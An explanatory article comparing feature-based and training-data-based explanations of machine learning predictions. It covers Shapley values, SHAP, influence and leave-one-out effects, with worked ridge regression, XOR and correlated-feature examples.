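# Explaining machine learning predictions by input features or by training data

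## What the two kinds of explanation answer

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets the parameters by fitting the function to past cases, and people then apply the fitted function to new ones, for example to read a scan or score a credit application. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell just by looking at them why the model made a particular prediction. Explanation methods try to supply the reason, and many belong to one of two families. A feature-centric explanation accounts for a prediction using the input's features, such as its columns, pixels or words. A data-centric explanation accounts for the same prediction using the training examples, or groups of them, that shaped the model.

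Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a low score and the lender refuses her the loan. According to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), two US statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require the lender to give her reasons. She will expect reasons that concern her own application, such as a low income or high debts. The lender's auditor may want a different explanation of the refusal, one that identifies which past loans to other people led the model to lower the score of applicants like her.

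### One prediction, two things to vary

Let $x$ be the application, $D$ the training set (the file of past loans) and $\theta$ the parameters. Training computes the parameters from the data, so $\theta$ is a function of $D$, and the prediction is

$$f(x;\,\theta(D)).$$

Feature attribution scores each feature of one input for its part in the prediction. It varies the input $x$ while holding the model's parameters $\theta$ fixed. Training data attribution scores each training example or group of examples for its effect on the prediction, so it holds $x$ fixed and varies the training data $D$.

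Each training example $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ pairs an input with a label, here an old application with the record of whether the borrower repaid. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction for an example falls from its label. In the standard setup, which Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, share with most of the literature, training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

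$$\theta(D) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

All $n$ past loans enter one sum and help determine the same parameters, so a loan from years ago can affect today's score. The notation is slightly simplified, because training a neural network usually stops short of the exact minimum, and where it stops depends on the random starting point as well as on $D$.

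A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, and each family has its own. For features, the comparison is between the real application and an altered one, $x'$, under the same model:

$$f(x;\,\theta(D)) - f(x';\,\theta(D)).$$

For training data, the application stays as it is and one past loan $z$ disappears from the file before training:

$$f(x;\,\theta(D)) - f(x;\,\theta(D \setminus \{z\})).$$

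This second difference is the leave-one-out effect of $z$. If $f$ is a score for approval and the difference is negative, including that old loan in the training data lowered the applicant's score. Koh and Liang (2017) pose the question this way in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They also consider changing the training example's values slightly instead of removing it.

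In work on automated decisions, "counterfactual explanation" usually has a narrower meaning: an explanation by input features, in which the input changes and the model stays the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The Oxford Internet Institute summarises it as a description of the minimum conditions that would have led to another decision, with no need to explain the algorithm's full logic. A case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if she earned £45,000.

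A gradient lists a function's slopes, one per variable, each showing how fast the output changes as that variable changes and the others stay fixed. Feature methods take the gradient of the prediction with respect to $x$, while data methods take the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, because training uses that gradient to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss. An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model as a whole. "Feature importance" refers to scores that rank features in either kind of explanation. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) describes the global kind as a feature's overall impact in the model's prediction logic. Training examples can also be scored locally or globally. For instance, an analyst can score a past loan for its effect on one applicant's prediction or on the model's accuracy across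 all applicants.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the two families are very alike and differ mainly in perspective. Both remove features or training examples and observe how the output changes, both use gradients, and both fit simple linear models to the results. Zhang and colleagues also include a third family, which scores a model's internal components, such as neurons. Their argument seems right about the techniques, but varying $x$ takes one more run of a trained model, whereas actually varying $D$ means training another model.

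### Whether the data belong in the explanation

The basic argument for data-centric explanation is that the learned rule is itself a product of the data. Most work on explaining black-box models takes the model as given and explains how it gets from input to output. Koh and Liang object that this leaves out "where the model came from". Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that predictions rely heavily on the training data, so an explanation should convey how the data affect them.

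Suppose a feature attribution shows that the applicant's postcode lowered her score by twelve points. The model may have learned its postcode rule from a thousand genuine defaults or from one branch that mislabelled its files, and the attribution would be the same either way. A better feature method would not help. If two training sets lead to the same $\theta$, they lead to the same function, and any method that uses only the function must return the same scores for both. Bacha and George give the example of a map that highlights the stripes in a picture of a zebra without indicating whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from some unrelated pattern in its training images. The title of the sentiment study refers to an odder case, in which the word "problems" counts toward a positive verdict on a text. A feature score can show this effect but not explain it, so the study mines the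 training texts for patterns in how people used the word.

The feature scores also depend indirectly on $D$. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) expresses an explanation as a function of a model, which is derived from a training set. An outlying or malicious training record can therefore distort the explanation as well as the prediction.

The basic reply is that the trained function alone determines the output for this input. If the bank deleted its training data $D$ after training, the model would still give the same applicant the same score. Whatever the data contributed is already in $\theta$, so a full account of $f$ at $x$ would fully explain the decision.

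We can sharpen the reply by copying every loan in the file once, so that $D$ doubles in size. The average loss is unchanged for every possible $\theta$, so the same $\theta$ minimizes it, and the applicant's score and all her feature attributions stay the same. But deleting one record now removes only one of two copies, so the leave-one-out effect of a typical loan drops by about half even though the decision is the same. Someone who accepts the reply will conclude that training data attribution describes the training procedure and not the decision. A defender of data-centric explanation can readily agree, because she was asking about the procedure.

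So the two sides mostly agree on the facts but mean different things by "why". Some real disagreement remains, because the reply depends on a *full* account of $f$ at $x$, and no feature method gives one. A feature method summarises a complicated function's behaviour in a handful of numbers, which loses information. If the lost information is easier to find by looking at training examples, which is an empirical question, then data-centric explanations can help even a person who cares only about this one decision. Bacha and George point out that training data attribution is also incomplete, since it can identify an old loan as influential without showing which entries in that loan made it so.

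### The Shapley value

Either kind of explanation has to divide one prediction among many contributors that act together, and methods in both families often borrow the same rule for doing it. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the study of groups that earn something jointly. Let the players join the group one at a time in a random order, and record how much the group's total earnings rise when player $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

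$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{|N|!}\sum_{O}\Big[v\big(P_i(O)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(O)\big)\Big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of players, $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ can earn by itself, $O$ runs over all $|N|!$ orders, and $P_i(O)$ is the set of players ahead of $i$ in order $O$.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a glove market with two players. One owns a left glove and the other a right glove. A pair sells for \$1, and a single glove is worth nothing. If the players join one at a time, the first adds \$0 and the second adds \$1. Each player is second in half of the possible orders, so each has a value of \$0.50.

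The Shapley value becomes useful when a second owner of a right glove joins the market. If either right glove is removed, the remaining players can still make a pair, so a leave-one-out test would score both right gloves at zero. The Shapley value gives each of them about \$0.17 and the left glove about \$0.67, because a given right glove completes the pair in one order out of six, when it arrives after the left glove and before the other right glove. Training data often contain substitutes like these. Brandsæter and Glad use the example of a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the $k$ past cases most similar to the new one. If the training data contain more than $k$ identical cases, deleting one of them changes no prediction, but deleting them all may change predictions a great deal.

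To explain a prediction by its features, the analyst treats the features as the players. In the version that Brandsæter and Glad review, $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ take the applicant's values and the rest take values from randomly drawn cases, minus the model's overall average prediction. To explain the prediction by the data, they divide the training set into groups, for example one per branch of the bank, and let $v(S)$ be the prediction for this applicant from a model trained only on the groups in $S$. Shapley values always sum to $v$ for all the players minus $v$ for none of them, so the feature scores sum to the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average one. The data scores sum to the applicant's prediction minus whatever value the analyst assigns to a model with no data. Brandsæter and Glad usually set that value to zero, and note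 that the mean outcome can be a better choice when the analyst has prior knowledge of it.

### The other "data-centric explanation"

In research on human-computer interaction, "data-centric explanations" often means something else. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, use the phrase for descriptions of the training data written for a system's users, and they studied how such descriptions affect users' trust and their sense of whether the system is fair. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) cites Anik and Bunt for a somewhat broader definition, analyzing patterns in the training data to justify a model's predictions, and contrasts this with "model-centric" methods such as SHAP, a popular way to approximate Shapley values for features. Brandsæter and Glad, meanwhile, list "Data-Centric Explanations" as a keyword for their method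 of scoring groups of training data.

A description of the bank's loan file would be the same for the refused applicant and for the next person in the queue, whose loan the bank approved. She could learn from it that the file contains few borrowers of her age, which may be worth knowing, but it would not connect those borrowers to her score. Attribution does, so only attribution is an alternative to feature scores for explaining a single prediction.

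### Where the methods came from

Explaining a fitted model by its data predates most of machine learning. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the estimated coefficients move when an analyst deletes one observation. He showed that a single regression on the full data provides the quantities needed to calculate this for all $n$ observations, without $n$ further regressions. One of his examples relates employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The model fit 1956 worst, but deleting 1951 moved the estimates most, and Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. The paper also measures how deleting an observation changes a single predicted value, which is the leave-one-out effect up to a change of scale. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning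 methods*, used the trained model as a measure of distance and retrieved the training cases that it treats as most similar to the new one. They had medicine in mind, where clinicians are used to reasoning from earlier cases. Similarity is weaker than influence, since a past case can closely resemble the new one but have had little effect on the model. Koh and Liang (2017) applied influence to neural networks, where no shortcut like Cook's gives the exact answer and retraining once per example takes far too much computation. They used influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how a prediction changes when one training example gets slightly more weight.

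## One prediction divided among features and among training examples

Ridge regression is simple enough that we can divide a prediction exactly, by hand, among features or among training examples. The method fits a linear function with a penalty on large weights. Bacha and George use it as a toy case with two features, in which every training example but one lies on the first axis. They leave the values as symbols, so the numbers below are made up to fit their set-up.

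The model predicts $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and training picks the weights that minimize

$$\sum_i \big(w^\top x_i - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

with $\lambda = 1$. There are three training examples: the input $(1,0)$ with label 1, $(2,0)$ with label 2, and $(0,1)$ with label 1. All three labels follow the rule $y = x_1 + x_2$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and $y$ the list of labels. The best weights are

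$$w = A X^\top y, \qquad A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $X^\top X + \lambda I$ has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $X^\top y = (5, 1)$, so the weights are $5/6$ and $1/2$. Let $x_* = (3,2)$ be the input whose prediction we want to explain. The model predicts $2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5$. The true rule gives 5, and the prediction is lower because the penalty shrinks the weights.

### Two exact splits

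That sum already splits the prediction by feature. Feature $k$ contributes $w_k x_{*k}$, which is 2.5 for the first feature and 1.0 for the second.

For the split by example, substitute the formula for $w$ into the prediction:

$$f(x_*) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i, \qquad \alpha_i = x_*^\top A\, x_i.$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights $\alpha_i$ are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so the three examples contribute 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0, which again add up to 3.5.

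*Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) interprets $\alpha_i$ as a measure of how close the new case is to training example $i$. The dot products of $x_*$ with the three training inputs are 3, 6 and 2. The weights $\alpha_i$ are these dot products adjusted for the penalty and for how similar the training inputs are to one another. The adjustment reduces the weights of $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ the most because these inputs point in the same direction and so largely duplicate each other.

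Both splits come from one table. The entry for example $i$ and feature $k$ is

$$c_{ik} = x_{*k}\,(A x_i)_k\, y_i.$$

| Training example | Label | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Contribution of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(2,0)$ | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Contribution of the feature | | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Column $k$ sums to $w_k x_{*k}$, and row $i$ sums to $\alpha_i y_i$. A feature-centric explanation gives the column sums in the bottom row, and a data-centric explanation gives the row sums in the last column.

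Whether a split by feature or by example is easier to read depends partly on the shape of the data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast inflation and growth, where an economist may have 150 correlated variables but a fairly short history, and knows something about what happened in each past quarter. Their models forecast US inflation badly for the third quarter of 2020, with some forecasts as low as −5% when the outcome was 4.5%. The split by example showed that the models gave heavy weight to the last quarter of 2008, when oil prices had also fallen sharply. Some also treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s, which gave those years of high inflation a negative weight and lowered the forecast further. An economist can reject those comparisons, and removing them brought the forecasts much closer to the outcome. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues concede that the split by example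 is not useful for some other data, such as a large file of unrelated cases in no particular order.

### Other labels, same weights

If the first two labels change from 1 and 2 to −3 and 4 and everything else stays the same, the model does not change. The labels affect the weights only through $X^\top y$, whose first entry is still $1\cdot(-3) + 2\cdot 4 = 5$. The weights are therefore still $5/6$ and $1/2$, the prediction is still 3.5, and the feature scores are still 2.5 and 1.0.

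The contributions of the examples become −1.5, 4.0 and 1.0, and the leave-one-out effects also change. Leaving out the first example means training on the other two, with $\lambda$ still at 1. With the original labels, the first weight becomes $4/5$ and the prediction drops to 3.4, so the effect of the first example is $3.5 - 3.4 = +0.1$. With the new labels, the first weight becomes $8/5$ and the prediction rises to 5.8, so the effect is $3.5 - 5.8 = -2.3$.

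| Training example | Contribution, labels 1, 2, 1 | Leave-one-out effect, labels 1, 2, 1 | Contribution, labels −3, 4, 1 | Leave-one-out effect, labels −3, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| $(2,0)$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

### Why a contribution differs from a leave-one-out effect

The contributions add up to the prediction under both sets of labels, but the leave-one-out effects do not. Because $\alpha_i$ depends on the inputs and not on the labels, the contribution $\alpha_i y_i$ is exactly how much the prediction would fall if example $i$'s label were changed to zero, whereas the leave-one-out effect is how much it would fall if the example were removed from the training set.

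An example with label zero still affects the fit, because it pulls the weights toward predicting zero at that input. If the example is gone, the remaining examples determine what the model predicts there. Let $f_{-i}$ be the model trained without example $i$. Some algebra gives

$$\text{contribution}_i = \alpha_i\,(y_i - 0), \qquad \text{leave-one-out effect}_i = \alpha_i\,\big(y_i - f_{-i}(x_i)\big).$$

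With the original labels, a model trained on only the other two examples predicts 0.8 at $(1,0)$. The actual label is 1, a difference of 0.2, and multiplying by the example's weight of 0.5 gives an effect of 0.1. With the new labels, the prediction is 1.6 and the actual label is −3, so the difference is −4.6 and the effect is −2.3. The two scores agree for the third example because without it the model predicts zero at $(0,1)$, since no other example has a nonzero second feature.

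Someone deciding whether to delete a record therefore needs the leave-one-out effect. The first example's contribution under the original labels is five times the effect of deleting it, because the second example provides nearly the same information.

Even an exact split by example is not unique. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use the slope of the loss at each example in place of the label. At the best weights, the pull from the examples' remaining errors exactly balances the pull of the penalty. For ridge regression, this gives

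$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\,x_i,$$

so example $i$ gets $\frac{1}{\lambda}(y_i - f(x_i))\,x_i^\top x_*$. With the original labels these scores happen to be 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0 again. With the new labels they are −11.5, 14.0 and 1.0, which also sum to 3.5. The two rules agree on the signs here but disagree a great deal about the sizes, and the prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An analyst who reports that an example "contributed 4.0" should state which rule produced the number.

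### What the trained function leaves out

In the ridge example, methods that use only the trained function and the input give the same scores whether the first label is 1 or −3, which supports the earlier argument about these methods.

Both sets of labels lie on the line where $y_1 + 2y_2 = 5$ and $y_3 = 1$, and all labels on that line give the same weights. In general, with $n$ examples and $p$ features, where $n$ is larger than $p$, the labels can move in at least $n - p$ independent directions without changing the model. With a thousand examples and ten features, that is at least 990 directions.

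The argument is weaker when there are more features than examples. If the training inputs are linearly independent, different labels produce different weights, and someone with the inputs could work out the labels from the weights. But a feature attribution does not include this calculation, and most people who receive one do not have the training inputs. Even then, different sets of inputs can produce the same function.

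Some feature methods do use data. SHAP explains a prediction relative to a set of background cases, which analysts often draw from the training set. For a linear model, when an absent feature takes its values from the background cases, SHAP's term for feature $k$ is $w_k(x_{*k} - \bar{x}_k)$, where $\bar{x}_k$ is the feature's average in the background. If the three training inputs are the background, the average prediction is 1.0 and the terms are about 1.67 and 0.83. These numbers are the same under both sets of labels because the inputs are the same and the background does not include labels.

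The objection succeeds when the inputs differ. If five copies of $(1,0)$, each labelled 1, replace the first two examples, the weights are again $5/6$ and $1/2$, but the background averages change, so SHAP's terms become about 1.81 and 0.92. SHAP's terms can therefore differ between two training sets that yield the same function. But the difference here reflects only the change in average inputs, and an analyst could produce the same shift by choosing another background for an unchanged model. Neither set of scores links the prediction to a particular training example.

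The more basic objection, that the trained function alone determines the output, also holds here, since raising the first feature by 1 raises the prediction by $5/6$ under either set of labels. But suppose that someone who maintains the model suspects that the first record is a data-entry error. Deleting it moves the prediction from 3.5 to 3.4 under the original labels, but to 5.8 under the new ones. The squared errors on the training examples also total about 0.4 under the original labels and 20.4 under the new ones, so she could see from the training file that the model fits the new labels badly. She could not learn any of this from the feature scores.

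### What an example's total leaves out

Bacha and George point out that in training data attribution, an example's score does not show which of its features mattered. This makes no difference in the table above, because each row has only one nonzero entry. It does matter for a ridge model with $\lambda = 1$ trained on a single example, $(1,1)$ with label 3. Both weights equal 1, so the model predicts 3 for both $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$. The training example contributes the full 3 to each prediction, but the first prediction comes entirely from feature 1 and the second entirely from feature 2.

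There are also two ways to divide an example's contribution among features. The table divides it by the features of the new input. Bacha and George divide it by the features of the training example, with the formula

$$y_i\,x_{ik}\,(A x_*)_k.$$

In the three-example model, no training input has nonzero values for both features, so $A$ is diagonal and both formulas give the same entries. They differ for the single training example $(1,1)$ and the new input $(3,0)$, where splitting the prediction according to the new input's features gives 3 and 0, while splitting it according to the training example's features gives 6 and −3.

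The score of −3 is negative, even though feature 2 is zero in the new input, because feature 2 accounts for part of the training example's label that feature 1 would otherwise account for. If we set feature 2 of the training example to zero and retrain, the prediction for $(3,0)$ rises from 3 to 4.5. The negative sign is therefore right, although the size of the score does not equal the effect of the change. In Bacha and George's simpler toy case, the whole prediction is attributed to one feature of one training example. For neural networks, training feature attribution estimates scores of this kind without an exact formula.

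### What fails in nonlinear networks

The table was possible because the prediction is a sum of separate terms for the features and the weights are a linear function of the labels. A neural network generally has neither property.

The model $f(x) = x_1x_2$ multiplies its two features and predicts 6 at $(3,2)$. Setting either feature to zero removes all 6, so the two effects add up to 12. The function has no separate term for each feature, so dividing the 6 between them requires a rule for sharing their joint effect. Shapley values with a baseline of zero assign 3 to each.

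The effects of individual training examples can fail to add up to the prediction, even in a two-layer network with no nonlinear units. Let $f(x) = abx$, and train $a$ and $b$ on two identical examples with input 1 and label 1, using squared error plus $a^2 + b^2$. The best product $ab$ is 0.5, so the model predicts 0.5 for the input 1. Changing just one label to zero, whichever it is, lowers the prediction by 0.5 to zero, so the two examples' effects add up to 1, twice the prediction. In a one-layer ridge model trained on the same data, the prediction is $2/3$ and each effect is $1/3$, so the effects do add up to the prediction.

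Goulet Coulombe and colleagues show how to write the predictions of random forests and boosted trees, which are nonlinear models that combine many decision trees, as weighted sums of training outcomes. *LGB+* (2026) does this for a forecasting model that mixes trees with linear terms, and divides each past quarter's weight between the trees and the linear terms. The sums are still exact, but training uses the labels to decide where each tree splits the data, so changing a label can change the weights. An example's contribution therefore no longer equals the effect of setting its label to zero.

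For neural networks, one approach is to apply ridge-like formulas to the last layer only. If the output layer is linear and all earlier layers are held fixed, the formula for $\alpha_i$ can use the last hidden layer's outputs as features. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe the result as a very accurate approximation rather than an identity, because ordinary training does not solve the last layer's ridge problem exactly. Yeh and colleagues propose a split that is exact if the last layer has a squared penalty on its weights and training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. If a network was trained without the penalty, they refit the last layer to reproduce the network's outputs. For an image classifier, the outputs rebuilt from the split had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual ones. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) instead replace the last layer with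 a support vector machine, a classifier that depends on a limited number of training examples. Their split is exact for the replacement, which may differ from the original network.

The sum holds the earlier layers fixed, so it omits the training examples' effect on the features those layers learned. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this dependence on the final layer as a drawback compared with influence functions, which can account for the whole model.

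It is possible to include every layer by following the whole course of training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proves that the prediction of a model trained by gradient descent approaches

$$f(x_*) = b + \sum_i a_i\,K(x_*, x_i)$$

as the training steps become infinitely small. Here $b$ is the untrained model's output for $x_*$. The function $K$ measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the parameters, added up over the path that the parameters took during training. For a linear model it reduces to the dot product of the two inputs. The factor $a_i$ is an average of the loss slopes at example $i$ along that path, and it also depends on $x_*$.

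In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) write a finite network's prediction as an exact sum over training examples, without needing infinitely small training steps, and compute it for small image classifiers. A nonlinear network's prediction can therefore be split exactly among training examples, but the calculation requires the parameters from every step of training, not just the training data and the finished network. Each example's share also depends on the path the parameters took during training, which all the other examples helped to determine, so removing one example's term from the sum does not give the prediction of a network trained without that example.

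## How feature importance is computed, and the input patterns it hides

In the ridge model, a feature's contribution was its weight times its value. Most models have no such terms, so feature methods usually change the input and observe how the output responds. The common methods differ in what they change and how they average the results, and the averaging can hide patterns that the model relies on.

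### What the common methods change and measure

Permutation importance scores each feature for the model as a whole. Using a dataset with known labels, the analyst shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling income, for example, gives each applicant another applicant's income and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. The score is the rise in error averaged over all rows, and usually over several shuffles. A partial dependence plot doesn't require labels. To draw one, the analyst sets a feature to the same value in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values to produce a curve.

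SHAP explains a single prediction by approximating the Shapley value of each feature, filling in absent features with values from background cases. Since $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, practical programs evaluate only a sample of them. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) describes an older version that, instead of filling in values, retrains the model on every subset of features, which takes far too much computation.

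LIME also explains a single prediction. It generates random points around the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to points nearer the input. Each feature's coefficient is its importance score.

The simplest gradient method reports the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline $b$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the input $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

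$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

These methods can disagree even about the model $f(x) = x_1x_2$ from the previous section, at the input $(3,2)$:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 |
| LIME, with points spread evenly around the input | about 2 | about 3 |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0,0)$ | 3 | 3 |
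| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, baseline $(1,1)$ | 3 | 2 |

All the rows are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a small increase in feature 2 has the larger effect because the model multiplies it by 3. The last row splits the difference from $f(1,1) = 1$ to $f(3,2) = 6$ between the two features, and feature 1 gets more of it because its value is further from the baseline.

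### Two bits that matter only together

XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both bits are fair coin flips, one model computes XOR perfectly, and a second is the additive model $1 - x_1/2 - x_2/2$. At the input $(1,1)$ both models output 0, and both have an average output of 0.5, so SHAP divides −0.5 between the bits in each case.

In the XOR model, fixing one bit leaves the average output at 0.5, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first bit fixed therefore contributes 0 and the second contributes −0.5. SHAP averages over both orders, so each bit gets −0.25. In the additive model, each bit contributes −0.25 whether it is fixed first or second. The two models get the same SHAP scores, but flipping one bit moves the XOR model's output to 1 and the additive model's output only to 0.5.

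| | XOR | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP score of each bit at $(1,1)$ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Output after flipping one bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output after flipping both bits | 0 | 1 |
| Partial dependence on one bit, at 0 and at 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling one bit | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Partial dependence does even worse on XOR than SHAP, since its curve is flat at 0.5 and makes both bits look irrelevant. Permutation importance detects both bits, because shuffling either one makes the model wrong half of the time. However, it does not show that the bits affect the output only in combination, because each bit also gets a score of 0.5 in a model that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and is tested against labels that follow the same sum.

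The importance score built into a model can be even more misleading. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), a paper on Shapley values and dependence, reports that when the boosted-tree program XGBoost was trained on XOR, its own importance score went entirely to one of the two bits. This is probably because the first split on either bit improves nothing, so the bit used in the second split gets all the credit.

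SHAP's equal scores follow from a general rule, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) states mathematically: the Shapley value divides the joint effect of a group of features equally among them. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each average zero, every feature gets $f(x)/d$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that this score does not depend on the feature's own value, and concludes that Shapley values are of limited use for models that are not additive.

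The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, compare a system whose decision is yes if either of two features is present with one whose decision is yes only if both are. For a case that has both features, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 under both systems, but removing one feature changes only the second system's decision. They also construct an example in which a third feature has a Shapley value of zero even though removing it reverses the decision. Its contribution is +1 in two of the six orders, −1 in two others and 0 in the rest, which average to zero.

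One fix is to score combinations of features as well as single features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) divides a prediction among subsets of features up to a chosen size. With subsets of up to two features, XOR at $(1,1)$ gets 0 for each bit and −0.5 for the pair, while the additive model gets −0.25 for each bit and 0 for the pair. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) similarly separates single-feature effects from pair effects in tree models. It splits the pair's effect equally between the two features and subtracts each half from that feature's SHAP score, which leaves a main effect of zero for both XOR bits.

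With more than two features, there are several reasonable ways to score combinations. *Faith-Shap* (2022) shows that the usual Shapley axioms no longer determine a unique set of scores, and that the scores from an older interaction index do not add up to the prediction. Limiting the size of the combinations scored can also hide the effects of larger ones. If the output depends on whether the number of ones among three fair bits is odd, the Shapley–Taylor index limited to pairs divides a three-way effect equally among three pairs. Raising the limit takes much more computation, since a hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Still, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes joint effects as central in applications such as drug combinations, where scores for single features would miss them.

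Other fixes avoid dividing the joint effect among features. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with independent features that average zero, SHAP gives every feature a score of 1, even though resetting $x_2$ or $x_3$ to zero lowers the output by 2. *Shapley Sets* (2023) groups $x_2$ and $x_3$ and gives the group a score of 2. For decisions, Fernández-Loría and colleagues list the smallest sets of features whose removal changes the outcome. In their first comparison, this method gives one set containing both features for the system that needs either one, and two sets of one feature each for the system that needs both.

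A training example shows the whole combination of feature values without any special method. If the training set of a one-nearest-neighbour model contains the four possible pairs of bits with their XOR labels, the explanation for $(1,1)$ is the training case $(1,1)$ with label 0. This case shows both bits but not the rule behind the label, because the explanation would be the same if the labels came from the additive model.

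The leave-one-out effect does distinguish the two sets of labels here. After deleting $(1,1)$, the nearest cases are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which both have label 1 under XOR and 0.5 under the additive rule, so the effects are −1 and −0.5 respectively. This works only because each case occurs once. If the inputs also included eight irrelevant bits, the retrieved case would show ten values without marking the two that matter. Training data attribution therefore helps mostly by supplying cases to compare, and someone still has to infer the rule from them.

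### Copies of one signal

Suppose that ten columns contain identical copies of one measurement with a variance of 1, and that the model predicts the label perfectly by averaging them. Shuffling one column replaces the measurement $z$ by another case's value $z'$ in a tenth of the average. The added squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z'-z}{10}\right)^2\right] = \frac{2}{100} = 0.02.$$

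Shuffling all ten columns together, so that each row receives another row's complete set, adds $\mathbb{E}[(z'-z)^2] = 2$. This is a hundred times the score of any one column and ten times the sum of all ten scores. Suppose the model also uses an unrelated feature with variance 1 and weight 0.2, and the label depends on it in the same way. Shuffling that feature adds 0.08, so it ranks above every copy, even though shuffling all the copies together adds 25 times as much.

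SHAP also splits the signal among the copies, but their scores add up to the measurement's full contribution. If the measurement averages zero and an applicant has the value 3, each copy gets 0.3 and the ten together get 3. An analyst who knows which columns belong together can sum their scores, but one who reads only the top of the ranking may miss them all. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) varied the correlation between two features, only one of which determined the outcome. The pair's importance stayed the same, but at perfect correlation each feature had half of it.

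The division of importance among copies can also be arbitrary. A model that uses only the first column makes the same predictions on this file, but the first column gets a permutation score of 2 and the other nine get zero. The random seed may affect which of these models training produces. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, reports that retraining with another seed changed which feature had the highest SHAP importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. It argues that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking can be both faithful to the individual model and stable across retrainings.

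Grouped permutation, which shuffles related columns together, recovers the full importance of 2 in the example. The analyst has to know the groups, and the method works less well when the groups are correlated, because shuffling then creates rows that never occur, such as a high income next to the spending of someone who earns very little. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) recommends permutation when the groups are nearly uncorrelated, because it is faster. Otherwise, it recommends retraining the model, leaving out one group at a time.

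A model retrained without one of the ten copies, though, loses no accuracy, because nine remain. That result is correct for someone deciding whether to stop collecting a column, but it misleads someone who wants to know what the current model uses.

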